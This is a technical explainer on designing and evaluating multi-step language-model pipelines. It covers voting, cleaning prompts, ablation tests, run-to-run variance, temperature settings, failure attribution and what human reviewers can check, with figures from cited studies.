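| Twelve votes, no cleaning | Whether cleaning is better than more votes |
| The best prompt, sent nine times | Whether different prompts help |
| One long reasoning call at the same price | Whether the pipeline is worth building |

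The harness should save the nine original outputs and reuse them in every version that needs them. Otherwise, a change in the score may come from new votes rather than from the missing prompt.

Removing one part at a time can make two useful parts look useless. If the quotation check and the explanation check would both correct "18 percent", removing either one changes nothing, but removing both leaves the error in place. The designer should therefore also run tests that remove overlapping parts together.

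Candussio uses this kind of test on the last stage of a three-stage chain. The first stage proposes an answer, the second comments on whether it is right, and the third decides. Candussio compares the answers of the second and third stages to see whether the third is necessary. The whole chain did better than asking the model to answer directly or to reason step by step. Because the chain makes three calls, a fair test would also compare it with a vote over three answers.

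Comparing a pipeline with a simple program can show how much the model calls add. Ought's pipeline for deciding whether a trial had used a placebo was right on 98 percent of 48 trials, up from 71 percent for the system it replaced. A keyword search for terms such as "placebo" and "open-label" was right on 94 percent, only two trials fewer. When the task was to describe the placebo, the pipeline scored 65 percent and the keyword search 10 percent, so the model calls were worth paying for only on this second task.

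For each cleaning prompt, the designer should count repaired and damaged answers separately, and distinguish format repairs from changes to the answer itself. If a prompt repairs 12 of 1,000 answers and damages 5, the net gain is 0.7 percentage points. However, if repairs and damage were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 14 percent of the time. The five damaged answers may also share a cause that the designer can fix.

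All these results apply to only one version of one model. A new model may make a cleaning prompt unnecessary or cause it to damage more answers, so the designer should rerun all the tests after every model update.

### Variation from run to run

Running the same system twice on the same cases usually gives two different scores. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 coding-agent set-ups ten times each on 500 real software faults. The best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Many papers report improvements of two or three points after a single run, so some of these may be luck.

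The standard deviation between runs was often around 1.5 points. With that much variation, an 80 percent chance of detecting a real two-point gain requires about nine runs of each version, and the same chance of detecting a one-point gain requires about 36. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that one configuration led another by 0.054 in a single run, but the lead shrank to 0.0035 with repeated runs, and the 95 percent interval included zero.

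The variation on a single task can be much larger. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expenses task in one run and 0.10 in another. A steady average can also hide changes in individual answers. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports three runs of GPT-5 in which the success rate was always close to 96 percent, but the number of valid test cases changed for 10 of the 43 requirements.

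Users may care more about consistency than about the average success rate. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4 percent of the faults on average. It would solve 52.9 percent at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5 percent in all five. Voting makes results more consistent. If each independent call about a claim is right 70 percent of the time, two single calls disagree 42 percent of the time, while two majority votes of nine calls each disagree 18 percent of the time.

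Setting the temperature to zero, on models that allow it, does not reliably eliminate variation between runs. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, the variation was never smaller at zero than at the normal setting. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, by contrast describes temperature zero as removing most of the variation, leaving only cases where the model rates two options as almost equally likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) supports the point about close calls, since small computing differences mattered for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but hardly at all for those near 0 or 1.

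Both patterns are plausible because the tasks differ in length. A coding agent makes many more close decisions than a short grammar answer involves. The agent's runs typically diverged within the first few percent of the text, after which each followed its own strategy. The tram pipeline lies between the two, and claims with close votes are the most likely to change verdict.

Temperature zero can also lower accuracy. One of the coding agents solved 20.4 percent of the faults at zero and 31.4 percent at its normal setting. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), temperature zero was the most accurate setting in 60 percent of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, but most differences were small.

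*GYROval* (2026) cites a warning from the researcher Miller that setting the temperature to zero can also make a test less informative. If a model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent across questions, then at temperature zero it always gets a question right if that chance is above one half and always gets it wrong otherwise. The test then needs three times as many questions to be as precise as one that samples each question many times. It is better to test the pipeline at the temperature it will use, and to repeat the test.

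### Three pipelines measured from end to end

*UNIBUC-SD at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Ghinea and Rîncu, 2025) describes a pipeline much like the running example, built for a competition on answering patients' questions from their medical records. Two open models, Gemma and Mistral, judged whether each passage in a record was relevant to the question. Gemma used one prompt and Mistral used two, and the majority of the three votes decided. Gemma then used another prompt to summarize the relevant passages with citations.

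| Relevance decision | Relevant passages found (of 138) | Irrelevant passages kept (of 239) | Right decisions (of 377) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, prompt A | 102 | 94 | 247 |
| Mistral, prompt A | 64 | 40 | 263 |
| Mistral, prompt B | 96 | 89 | 246 |
| Majority vote | 91 | 65 | 265 |

The vote made only two more correct decisions than its best member. Its advantage was better balance, because Mistral with prompt A missed more than half of the relevant passages. All the models made the same mistake on eight passages, which no vote could have corrected.

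Ghinea and Rîncu also tested parts of the pipeline separately. Summarizing the filtered passages instead of the whole record raised the score from 45.6 to 48.1. Having Mistral correct Gemma's summaries improved readability by only 0.02, and the corrected versions often exceeded the 75-word limit. On the final test, the complete system scored 53.8 for factual accuracy, while the organizers' baseline, a single prompt to a larger Llama model, scored 33.6.

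The gain is large, but the baseline was weak. On the development cases, the baseline scored 43.1, while marking every passage as relevant scored 48.8. The paper does not compare the vote with three samples from the best single prompt, so it is unclear whether using different prompts and models produced the gain.

Ensembles also suit the screening of research abstracts, because a systematic review can require people to read tens of thousands of them. In *LLM-based Multi-Agent Collaboration for Abstract Screening towards Automated Systematic Reviews*, Akinseloyin, Jiang and Palade (2026) ranked 66,622 papers from 28 reviews. Three small models scored each paper against the review's criteria, and a program averaged the scores. The table gives mean average precision, which is higher when relevant papers are nearer the top of the list.

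| Method | Reviews of diagnostic tests | Reviews of treatments | Cost of all reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model (GPT-4o mini) | 0.271 | 0.395 | $28 |
| Average of three models | 0.341 | 0.462 | $111 |
| Average after a debate | 0.328 | 0.456 | $526 |
| Larger model weights the three answers | 0.345 | 0.452 | $1,613 |

Averaging clearly beat each of the three models, and the more expensive methods added little or nothing. Two comparisons are missing: three samples from a single model, which would show whether the gain came from using different models, and the larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, screening the papers by itself.

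Akinseloyin and colleagues also estimate that averaging could save 61 to 68 percent of the reading if reviewers stopped after finding 95 percent of the relevant papers. In a real review, reviewers don't know when they have reached 95 percent, so the practical saving is less certain.

In the third case, the complex pipeline performed worse. *Helpful vs. Harmful Complexity for Forecasting*, by a developer of forecasting bots, describes a test on 30 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Three versions used separate steps to search the web, summarize the research and make five forecasts, which the harness averaged. One version searched once, another searched three times with the same model, and the third used three different models. All three versions' forecasts were far from the crowd's on the same three questions.

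A single call to GPT-5-mini, which did its own searching, was far off on only two questions and was significantly closer to the crowd overall. A single call to GPT-5.1 was closer still. Splitting the work apparently prevented the model from searching again when its reasoning raised a new question.

The developer scored the bots against the crowd's forecasts instead of the outcomes, so a bot that was better than the crowd would have lost points. A bot that searches the web might also find the crowd's forecast. The test did not include an average of several single calls or a multi-step version with GPT-5.1. Its result is good evidence against these pipelines, but weak evidence against averaging forecasts in general.

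### Finding the step that failed

When a final output is wrong, the designer needs to know which step to change. Reading the records of failed runs takes a long time, so researchers have tried giving them to a model and asking it to identify the step that caused the failure. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested recent models on failed runs in which people had marked the decisive mistake.

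| Model | Right step, short records (9 steps on average) | Right step, long records (29 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 29% |

There were only 28 long records, judging by the percentages, so the differences between models on them mean little. Models were better at naming the agent responsible, and the best one was right on 82 percent of the long records.

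The internal activity of small open models seems to contain more information about the mistake than their written answers do. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, a simple classifier that read this activity found the right step in 44 percent of short records, compared with 21 percent for the best prompt. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) also avoids asking a model for a written answer. Its lightweight program found the right step more often than methods based on language models and took 79 percent less time than the fastest of them.

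Incomplete records make it harder to find the step that caused a failure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs with everything that each step had received and returned. A model that could search these records named the right step in 30 percent of cases, compared with 19 percent without the inputs. Letting it also rerun the system from a suspected step raised the 30 percent to 33. These tests used older models, but a harness should still save each call's full prompt as well as its reply.

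Often there is also no single right answer about which step was at fault. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked the faulty steps in 289 records and differed in up to about 60 percent of cases. One expert might think that an agent should have searched the web first, while another would accept starting with code. Some of the low scores in the table may therefore reflect reasonable disagreement. The paper also found that sampling a model several times produced many of the explanations the experts gave, so a list of possible faulty steps is more useful than a single one.

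Chen, Wang and colleagues settle some of these disputes by attributing an error to a later step if that step was supposed to catch it and didn't. If "18 percent" reached the final output of the tram pipeline, they would attribute the error to the quotation check rather than to the call that misread the report, though a designer would probably want to fix both.

The tram pipeline is short enough to test directly. The designer replaces one saved output with a correct version, reruns the later steps and checks whether the final output is now correct. If the final output is still wrong after the designer corrects the chosen output before cleaning, one of the cleaning prompts is introducing an error.

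### What people can review

A pipeline produces intermediate texts that people can read, which Ought considers a reason to build one. *Iterated Decomposition* argues that judging a system only by its results rewards answers that look good. This matters most for tasks such as long-range forecasting, where an answer's quality depends on its assumptions and evidence, and nobody can check the result for years. Supervising each step would let people find bad reasoning before it leads to a convincing answer.

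Separate calls also make it easier to tell what influenced the result. When a model reasons at length in a single call, its written reasoning may not be what led to its answer. But if a second call receives only the first call's text and has no other way to solve the task, that text must have influenced the result. The tram pipeline only partly guarantees this, because two of its cleaning prompts also receive the report.

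Ought's researchers used a tool that displays every call and its inputs, found the step that failed most often, improved it and tested again. In the placebo task, for example, they traced all 14 wrong classifications to a selection step that had not found the clearest passage. Over several rounds, accuracy rose from 25 to 65 percent for describing placebos and from 53 to 70 percent for describing adherence. The researchers had the correct answers throughout, so their results show that readable steps help a developer improve a pipeline, but not whether a reviewer without the answers would notice a faulty step.

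More steps also mean more text to read. In the earlier cost estimate, the twelve calls produce 20,500 tokens per claim, about two-thirds as much as the transport report itself, so reading all of it would save a reviewer little effort over reading the report. Providers also hide the reasoning tokens included in that total.

Reviewers cannot check everything, so the harness can show them only the words that each cleaning prompt changed, which usually take a few seconds to read. It can also send them the claims with close votes, plus a random sample of the rest, because unanimous verdicts are sometimes wrong too.

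This works only if the vote count is kept through the cleaning. After three cleaning prompts, a verdict that won by five votes to four looks the same as one that won nine to none. Cleaning can even remove the last signs of doubt, for example by shortening "on balance, the report does not support the claim" to "unsupported". In one of Patel and colleagues' examples, a three-to-two split over the severity of a security problem led to human review, even though further votes had produced a clear majority. A reader who saw only the final answer would have had no reason to ask for that review. The harness itself should save all nine verdicts and add the vote count to the final output, in a field that no cleaning prompt can edit.
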